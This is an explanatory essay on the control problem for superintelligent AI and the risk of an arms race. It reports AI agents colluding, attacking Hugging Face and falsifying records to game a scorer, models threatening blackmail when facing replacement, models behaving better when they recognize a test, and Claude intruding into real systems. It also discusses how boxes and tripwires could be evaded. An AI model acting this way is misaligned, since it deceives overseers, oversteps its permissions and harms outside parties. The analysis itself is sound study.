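# The Control Problem for Superintelligent AI and the Risk of a Great-Power Arms Race

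## What the control problem is and how it connects to an arms race

The control problem is how to ensure that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people does what they intend, and that they can still correct it when it does not. Mathematicians raised the problem in the 1950s and 1960s. It has since become a matter of international politics too, because the companies and countries that might build such a system are competing with one another and may be unwilling to take the time that work on control requires.

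### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and pick up most other office work would qualify, but a chess program would not, however well it played. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field, so a machine that outdid every living mathematician but negotiated no better than an average diplomat would not qualify. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice.

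No existing system is superintelligent, but the best models of December 2026 are hard to place on the scale below that level. They work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models have a 50% success rate on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person as long as 27 hours. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. Many others expect it within a decade.

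Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people intend, so that it behaves well without anyone forcing it to. Control includes alignment, as well as every means of stopping or correcting a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It goes on making bottles that nobody buys, and the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An aligned factory would have made only as many bottles as he could sell. Even with the wrong goal, a controllable factory would have let him see the unsold stock in time and switch off the line.

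In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI. A coding agent that writes training software for its successor is a small example. Rendall and colleagues think such agents' current role in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the process.

If each pass through the loop is faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast growth in AI capability. Suppose one generation of AI needs twelve months to build the next, and each new generation works twice as fast as the one before. The intervals are then 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and their sum stays below 24 months however many generations there are. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, by just enough to cancel the extra speed, the interval stays at twelve months and there is no intelligence explosion.

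It is unclear which picture is closer to the truth. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) lean towards the slower one, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to eventually determine the pace of progress. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think it likely that continued scaling would produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years.

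### Where the idea came from

In 1951, Alan Turing thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the text in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments.

Wiener argued that learning machines arrive at strategies their programmers did not foresee, and that they work so fast that people may understand what happened only when the task is over. He rejected the common belief that a machine can only give back what its makers put in, and so must remain subject to them. He was writing about programs such as Arthur Samuel's checkers player at IBM, and reported that such machines could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

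A stop switch does not remove the difficulty, because somebody has to know when to press it. Wiener compares a person without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. If people cannot intervene in time, the outcome depends on the goal they chose at the start, so they had better be sure that it is "the purpose which we really desire". In his gravest example, armies would have to use war games to train a learning machine for nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points even if the nation was lost. He closes by arguing that the value of scientific knowledge does not show that rushing to use new powers is always better.

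In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) explained how machine intelligence could undergo runaway growth. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such activities would design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage often leave out that condition, including the one that opens AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's analysis of the intelligence explosion.

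The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the control problem in a chapter of that name in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that developers must have their methods of control in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might hold a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz traces how the same idea later entered arguments about countries, with a state rather than a machine holding the lead.

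In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the problem lies in how researchers define AI. They have always counted machines as intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve the objectives people give them. If the objective is badly chosen, greater intelligence makes the outcome worse. Russell's example is the software that selects what people see on social media, whose designers want clicks. The software can get clicks by showing people what they like, but it can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, which can work better. Russell proposes machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine would have reason to ask permission and to let people correct it or switch it off. Russell concedes that this is difficult because some eight billion people have differing objectives.

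### Two agency problems

Bostrom described the control problem as a special case of what economists call the principal-agent problem. In its summary of the chapter, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) illustrates this with a house purchase. A buyer (the principal) who has no time to look around hires an agent to view houses and negotiate the price. The agent wants the fee, will never live in the house, and knows far better than the buyer how many houses he really visited. He can use what the buyer doesn't know to serve his own interests at the buyer's expense.

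To build a superintelligence, a sponsor, such as a government or a group of investors, has to get the developers to serve its interests, and the developers have to get the AI to serve theirs. Sponsors can use familiar tools with developers, such as contracts, audits, or pay in company shares, so that managers gain when the owners do. Bostrom regards this first problem as a standard difficulty and uses the term "control problem" only for the one between the developers and the AI.

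The standard tools are poorly suited to that relation. An auditor can usually follow what a manager did, but the developers of a superintelligence would be supervising a system that understands its work better than they do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, notes that observing the system's behavior also provides only weak evidence. Bostrom therefore considers either limiting what an AI can do or shaping its goals.

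The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in the same guide, does not see the control problem as so special. He calls it an engineering matter and says that if people dislike what an AI decides, they will reprogram it, as they correct other mistakes. Kelly and Bostrom disagree about whether people could still do this once the system is more capable than its engineers.

A government that sponsors AI development could solve one of the two problems without solving the other. If the developers control their AI but the government does not control the developers, a company gains powers that the state thought it was paying for. If the developers are perfectly loyal but cannot control the AI, the state gains nothing from their loyalty. Solving both problems gives the government what it wants, which is good for everyone else only if the government's aims are good.

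### What a rival changes

A developer with no rivals could work on control for as long as necessary, but one with rivals risks falling behind. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a careless developer can catch up while a careful one is testing. A laboratory with a six-month lead can spend six months on safety before it loses first place, which is not enough if the work takes a year.

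The conflict is only partial. Arbel and Tokson point out that users care about reliability as well as raw ability. Safety work that makes a product more reliable may cost its developer little. The safety work most at risk is work with no quick return, such as finding out whether a system that behaves well in tests would behave well elsewhere.

One careful developer cannot solve the control problem for everyone. *Superintelligence 13* says that confining a superintelligence or limiting its abilities mostly delays the problem, because an unconstrained system will overtake the controlled one as soon as someone else is less careful. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, since even a constrained system could perhaps help people reach a safer position.

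Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing to build superintelligent AI: a rival may get there first, the rivalry may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI. States have lived with the first two for centuries, but loss of control is new and would harm the winner too. Mateusz quotes an argument that this is a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

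That conclusion depends on the winner of the race being unable to control the system it builds. Rendall and colleagues recount that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, drew the opposite lesson in 2024. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of that time to work on alignment, so staying ahead improves safety. Both camps accept that safety takes time. They disagree about whether the leader would use its lead that way, and whether trying to build a lead would make the rival hurry.

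### Three different races

People who speak of "the AI race" may mean any of three competitions, and much of the public argument slides from one to another.

Companies compete for customers and investment, and several are also competing to be first with AGI. Most of these companies are American. An essay in The Wire China describes the race to AGI as one between US firms, with the prospect of Chinese AGI as the justification. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that by March 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year.

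States compete for the economic and military uses of AI. They compete over factories, chips, weapons and foreign markets, and China is plainly taking part. Brookings describes Chinese developers as pressing ahead on efficiency, on worldwide adoption of their models and on putting AI into physical products such as cars and robots. Arbel and Tokson stress that this competition has no end point, and a lead in it tends not to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1. Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, as it is in any other major industry.

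A race between states for superintelligence would be different because its prize is a decisive strategic advantage. If such an advantage exists, one state could win the race outright, and the others might never catch up. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had this kind of race in mind in 2024 when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Whether China is taking part in such a race is disputed.

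Other divisions are possible. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five races between the two countries, one of them a "race to the bottom". But the threefold division is useful because people often take evidence about one competition as proof of another. Chinese subsidies for robots, for example, show that China wants an economic lead, but not that Beijing is trying to build a superintelligence before Washington does. The absence of a race between states would not by itself make anyone safe, because companies competing only with one another could still produce a superintelligence that no government had asked for.

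### Hazard and equilibrium

A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 per cent, so the risk is 9.6 per cent. Over fifty years the risk is 39.5 per cent. The length of the dangerous period therefore matters as much as the yearly hazard. Ten years at 2 per cent and twenty years at 1 per cent both carry a risk of about 18 per cent, so a policy that halves the hazard but doubles the dangerous period barely changes the total risk.

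An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose that two laboratories each choose to be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each gets 3 points, and if both are hasty, each gets 2. If only one is hasty, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. Haste gives a laboratory one more point whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be hasty, although both would be better off if both were careful. Now suppose that mutual haste causes a disaster that leaves each with 0 points. Against a hasty rival, a laboratory now gets 1 point for being careful and 0 for being hasty, so mutual haste is no longer an equilibrium. Each laboratory would still prefer to be the only hasty one.

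## Why a superintelligence would be hard to control

Writers who expect a superintelligence to escape control mostly make the same argument. They argue that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and keep people from switching it off. Developers cannot rule out a dangerous goal by watching how the system behaves in tests, and if it gains a decisive strategic advantage, they may not get a second chance. The argument also assumes that capability rises quickly, because a slow rise would leave time to find mistakes while they were still small.

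### Intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at choosing means to ends, and the thesis is hard to deny on that definition. A program that is very good at finding plans can look for plans that cure malaria or plans that fill warehouses with paper clips. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system could not have a goal too complicated for it to represent.

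Some philosophers object that a sufficiently rational being would discover what is morally right and act on it. This assumes that there are moral facts to discover and that discovering them motivates people or machines to act on them. The second assumption is doubtful even for people, who often know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Müller and Cannon (2022) raise a subtler objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*. They accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at reaching given ends, but argue that the forecast that machines will outdo people at everything is about general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to question their own goals. One reply is that a machine could question its goals and still keep them, because it would judge any proposed change by the goals it already had.

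That reply probably successfully defends the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible. The thesis implies that intelligence alone would not make a machine good, but it gives no reason to think a bad goal is likely. Developers train models on human writing and reward conduct that people approve of, so the models' goals are not drawn at random.

### Why many goals favor power and survival

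Russell points out that a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Steve Omohundro argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as money, computing power, and protection against anyone changing their goals. Bostrom calls this tendency instrumental convergence.

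Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, which has states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could expect from there, averaged over many different reward functions, so a powerful state is a good place to start when the agent's goal is not yet known.

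A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or carry on and choose any of three others. In the long run, only the reward in the final state matters. Four different reward values can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of these, and in the other 18, or 75 per cent, the optimal agent carries on. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, the figure is 99 per cent. The theorems extend this result to any finite environment in which one action leaves open a copy of every option that another action leaves open, plus others. In such an environment, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favor the action that keeps more options open.

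The theorems do not show that a trained AI will seek power. "Most" here means most rearrangements of a reward function, counted equally, and training does not pick goals that way. Many of the rearranged functions reward states that no developer would want. The theorems also describe optimal agents that see the whole environment, whereas training produces imperfect systems that may not pursue the reward at all. Turner himself has since warned against using the result to forecast what training will produce. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality, but it too counts possible settings of a system without showing which setting training would select. Seeking power in this sense can also be harmless, as when a student chooses a broad degree to keep several careers open.

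The strength of an AI system's incentive to seize resources depends on its goal. A system that has one minute to answer one question gains little by taking over a power station, but a system that has a long-term, open-ended goal and will use almost any means to reach it could gain a great deal. Companies are moving closer to building the second kind of system as they design agents for longer and longer tasks, though a long task does not by itself give an agent a goal that continues after the task ends.

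### What good behavior in tests can prove

Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system with goals its makers would reject behaves well while it is weak, then acts on those goals once they can no longer stop it. A misaligned system that understood its position would therefore pass the same tests as an aligned one.

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model is treacherous, meaning that it would behave well in any test it recognized but misbehave in real use. If such a model would recognize every test, 10,000 clean results leave the chance at 10 per cent. But if it would mistake one test in a thousand for real use, and misbehave each time, its chance of a clean record is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Clean results would then be strong evidence that the model is not treacherous. They would be much weaker evidence if a treacherous model would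 wait to misbehave until it was nearly certain that it was in real use.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only if the trials resemble real use. Trials of a superintelligence cannot fully resemble real use, because no test can safely include a real opportunity to seize control.

Models recognize some tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, according to its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Its good behavior therefore seems to have depended partly on recognizing tests. The researchers could see this because the model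 often wrote down its suspicion, and a model that did not would be harder to check.

An AI can also do harm by mistaking the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, so actions that would have been harmless in a simulation affected real systems.

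These cases also show how long misbehavior can go unnoticed in a company's own records. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents. It missed a batch of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

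### Why there might be no second try

Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is better. This works because engineers can still make changes after the collapse. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition, could prevent people from correcting the mistakes they made in building it.

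If a failure to control a superintelligence is irreversible, a success rate that would be good in most young technologies is far too low. Suppose each attempt to build a controllable superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of success. If developers can recover from failures, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 99.9 per cent. If they cannot recover, the first attempt must succeed, and the chance is 90 per cent. If ten developers each make one independent attempt and any failure is final for everybody, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

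It is less clear how an AI would get such an advantage. Bostrom imagines a system that excels at hacking, persuasion, strategy and inventing new technology, and uses these skills to acquire everything else. Rendall and colleagues add that AI systems could copy themselves, and might eventually outnumber people as well as outthink them. But an intelligent system does not automatically have factories, soldiers or electricity, and someone might notice it acquiring them. Several AI systems of similar strength, with different owners, might also keep one another in check. The claim about a second try therefore holds only if a system gains the advantage before people discover that its goals are wrong. How likely that is depends largely on how fast capability grows.

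### How fast capability could grow

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement could be dangerous. It would probably speed up capability growth more than safety research or public deliberation. Each new model could be a larger jump from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. A single misaligned AI working on its successors could also corrupt all of them.

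Most of Ord's paper is about the mathematics. Many recent models start from the equation Ȧ = kA^r, where A is some measure of capability, Ȧ is its rate of growth, k is a constant and r sets how strongly existing capability increases further growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A approaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100 per cent a year, then after four years it is about 19 when r is 0.8, about 55 when r is 1 and 3,125 when r is 1.2. In the last case, the singularity comes at five years.

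In models where AI does the research and computing power stays fixed, r equals 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, since some of them will duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. These models allow for diminishing returns and predict an explosion only if the extra AI labor outweighs them, which requires λ to exceed β.

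Ord objects that such equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas a real AI must finish building its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the time each AI takes to do this the generation time. He proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on have a finite sum, but if they shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is infinite and there can be no singularity, however large each improvement is.

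Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but better pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. In the earlier example, successive generations of AI took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If no generation can take less than a month, the later ones would arrive monthly and there would be no singularity. But if each monthly generation doubled capability, a year would still bring a 4,096-fold increase.

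Ord finds it plausible that AI capability will first grow exponentially at human speed. The growth rate would then climb as AI takes over the research, level off much higher, and finally fall as capability nears some limit. The dangers could arise even without all of this. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord also warns that nobody can confirm or rule out a coming singularity from growth over a limited period, because the outcome depends on whether the pattern continues.

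### What the measurements show

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 50% of the time. On METR's original chart, this horizon doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

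Models do worse at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model for writing code that runs or a proof that passes a check, but rewarding it for choosing a promising research direction is harder because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

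The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error.

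The trend may not describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Ord also argues that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, and that a system with such reliability could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

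A more direct measure is how much faster a company's research goes with AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check why METR attributes so much of the change to AI. METR also reports that much of what it saw had several plausible readings.

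*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more research labor the company would need to double its overall rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capability depends on computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. If computing power grows as before, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Efficiency in turn depends on researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so the company needs four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

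Cotra thinks the effect could compound very quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that would let a company do without human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. But there is also reason for doubt, because in Cotra's calculation a tenfold gain in labor only doubled progress. The next doubling will need a much larger gain, and no one knows whether better models will provide it.

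### The case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest sceptical pieces. He regards an intelligence explosion as an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly good evidence, and he finds the evidence thin.

Thorstad points out that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that keeping up the historical growth in chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow step can also hold back a process even when every other step speeds up. Researchers who think ten times faster, for example, still have to wait for experiments to run. Physical limits also constrain chips and energy. Huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. Chess programs improved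 by a roughly constant number of rating points a year while their hardware improved exponentially.

Ord's analysis contains an answer to the chess example. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in that measure. It is unclear which of the two better represents intelligence, so the example doesn't show whether returns are diminishing. Bottlenecks, such as Ord's minimum generation time, are a better argument against very rapid growth. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which surveys such criticisms, lists scarce computing power as another possible bottleneck and cites recent work on whether it would prevent such growth.

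Thorstad therefore has a good case against confident forecasts of runaway growth. He has a weaker one against a burst of a few years that ends well above human level, and that would be enough for the control problem. People at the leading companies take the possibility seriously too. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the contributors to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

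In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a different step in the argument by distinguishing capability from power. They argue that a capable system gets power only if people give it access, money and authority, which people do slowly in areas where mistakes can do serious harm. Electricity took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign them. A company whose AI misread simple instructions would find out in minor tasks long before it put the system in charge of anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safety has to depend entirely on alignment. Audits, restricted permissions, monitoring and emergency stops already protect people against unreliable software and colleagues.

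Although AI spreads slowly through the economy, the companies that build it can give a new model research work on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers, regulators or insurers. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that systems have only the access people meant to give them, but in 2026 some systems obtained much more.

### What real systems have done

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large number of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Some tasks happened to be impossible, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and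 files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass. They wrongly believed that the scorer would examine how they had reached their answers. In their recorded reasoning, they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment, but they joined in anyway. One agent became an organizer and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and the investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

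The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. These limits affect the exact counts more than the main finding, since the messages themselves survive.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases that Anthropic judged much less severe than the intrusions it had reported in the summer. Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

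Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argue that the hacking incident was a security failure, and that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They are right that OpenAI had set impossible tasks and isolated its agents badly, and the company is responsible for both its poor security and its agents' behavior. But poor security doesn't explain why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face after noting that doing so was outside their task. It only explains how they were able to.

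The incident is real but limited evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents' narrow aim was to get a passing score, and to achieve it they sought information, access, allies and influence over the records that people would use to judge them. Nobody had told them to seek these things. However, all of it served the immediate task. The investigators' main findings include no sign of a lasting ambition to gain power or survive, and many agents stopped when their runs ended.

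Earlier experiments seemed to show a desire for survival more directly. Anthropic placed models in fictional companies, where some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now thinks the behavior came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. It also says it has removed the behavior from newer models. If so, the models were imitating a familiar character more than reasoning from a goal to the means of achieving it, and better training could correct the fault. The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain this way, because the agents' reasoning connected each step to the score.

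The incident also weakens the hope that many AI systems would restrain one another. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated against the restrictions they all faced. But these agents shared a developer and an interest in cheating the same scorer, so systems with different owners and conflicting aims might behave differently.

These incidents are weak evidence about whether an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage or whether an intelligence explosion is coming. The agents disrupted a test and broke into a company, and people then investigated them, a second chance that a superintelligence might not allow. The incidents are stronger evidence about present-day control, because developers trained these models to follow instructions and the models still broke rules they could state correctly. Investigators could establish this because the agents left tens of thousands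 of messages and a written record of their reasoning. If a more capable system left no record of wrongdoing, it might have better values and have done nothing wrong, or it might have learned to hide the evidence, and its developers could not tell which from its behavior alone.

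## Ways to control a superintelligence and their limits

A dangerous system could behave well in every test, so developers need ways of controlling a superintelligence that do not depend on watching it. Bostrom divides the methods into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. He finds weaknesses in all of them, so he asks which combination would suit a given situation, according to *Superintelligence 14*, part of the reading guide to his book.

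### Limiting what an AI can do

Boxing means cutting an AI off from the world. A physical box keeps it away from robot arms, networks and other equipment. IEET points out that an AI might still send radio signals by moving electrons inside its processor, so the box might also have to be a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. An informational box restricts what the AI can learn and communicate. In the strictest version, people type questions and the AI may only answer yes or no.

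Even if a superintelligence is confined to a box and can only answer yes or no, somebody reads the answers and acts on them, and it might manipulate that person into letting it out. Such a strict box also wastes most of the AI's abilities, since it cannot write a program or run a laboratory. Its owners would therefore be tempted to loosen the restrictions gradually. OpenAI's isolation failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, even though they were far from superintelligent.

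Incentive methods place an AI in an environment where cooperating serves its goals. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only a series of secret numbers. Its makers create the numbers in advance, hand them over at intervals and destroy them if the AI tries to seize them. The first number gives the AI 99 per cent of the maximum satisfaction it can have, the next gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of receiving each number by cooperating, it can expect 0.99 of its maximum. If rebelling cuts its chance of getting the first number to 98 per cent, the expected value of that number is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.970. All the later numbers together add at most 0.01, so even if rebelling secured every one of them, the total would be about 0.980, which is less than the AI can expect from cooperating.

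The scheme works only while the AI trusts the people who hold the numbers. If it feared that they might die, lose their jobs or make a mistake, it might take precautions dangerous to everyone else. People would also have to be able to tell whether the AI had really served them. *Superintelligence 13* lists another incentive, in which an AI suspects that it is in a simulation and behaves well to please whoever is running it. But in 2026 Claude broke into real systems partly because it believed it was in a simulation.

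Stunting means giving an AI slow hardware, little memory or little data. Too much stunting reduces the AI to ordinary software, but a system that is stunted too little can overcome its handicaps. The right amount is hard to find because people may not realize how much a clever system could infer from a narrow set of data. For example, an AI that knew only about peptide chemistry might still work out a good deal about the people who collected the data.

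Tripwires shut a project down when something alarming happens. According to IEET, they can detect attempts to escape, test regularly for new abilities, or monitor the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, for example in how it represents its goals. Bostrom thinks tripwires are useful during development, especially alongside other methods. But a very capable AI might find a way around them, and developers who keep having to stop might lose patience and loosen them.

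The reviewer Brian Clegg, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, thought that Bostrom had neglected the simple option of pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. That would work against an AI that depended on one power station, if people knew in time that they needed to do it.

### Shaping what an AI wants

The most obvious way to give an AI good motives is to write them down, which Bostrom calls direct specification. The usual example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) describes how a literal-minded superintelligence might obey this law by putting everybody into an artificial coma to keep them safe. A more careful definition of harm would rule out comas but would have gaps of its own, as every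 legal code does. *Superintelligence 14* replies that such stories only show what happens when a few people think about the problem briefly, and nobody knows how good a specification a thousand researchers could write in ten years.

This difficulty looks smaller than it did in 2014. Language models learn from human writing, and a good one can explain why a person who asks to be kept safe does not want to be put in a coma. But a model that understands what people want may still not act on it, and direct specification does not solve that problem.

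Domesticity gives an AI modest goals, so that it has no reason to interfere with most of the world. The standard example is an oracle, which only answers questions. But an oracle whose main goal was to be correct might keep seeking more computers to check its answers. To prevent this, its makers would have to define what counts as a small effect on the world, and the AI would have to interpret that definition as they intended.

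Indirect normativity gives the AI a procedure for working out what it should value. For example, its makers might tell it to do what they would have wanted if they had thought long and hard. This leaves the most difficult thinking to the system best able to do it, but a small error in the procedure could have enormous consequences, and the AI might be too powerful for anyone to correct by the time they appeared.

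Augmentation starts with a being whose motives are already good, such as a decent person, and makes it more intelligent. Philosophical Disquisitions warns that the process could magnify the person's faults or corrupt a sound character. The method can also be used only if superintelligence is developed from human brains, and the leading companies are taking a different approach.

### The off-switch game

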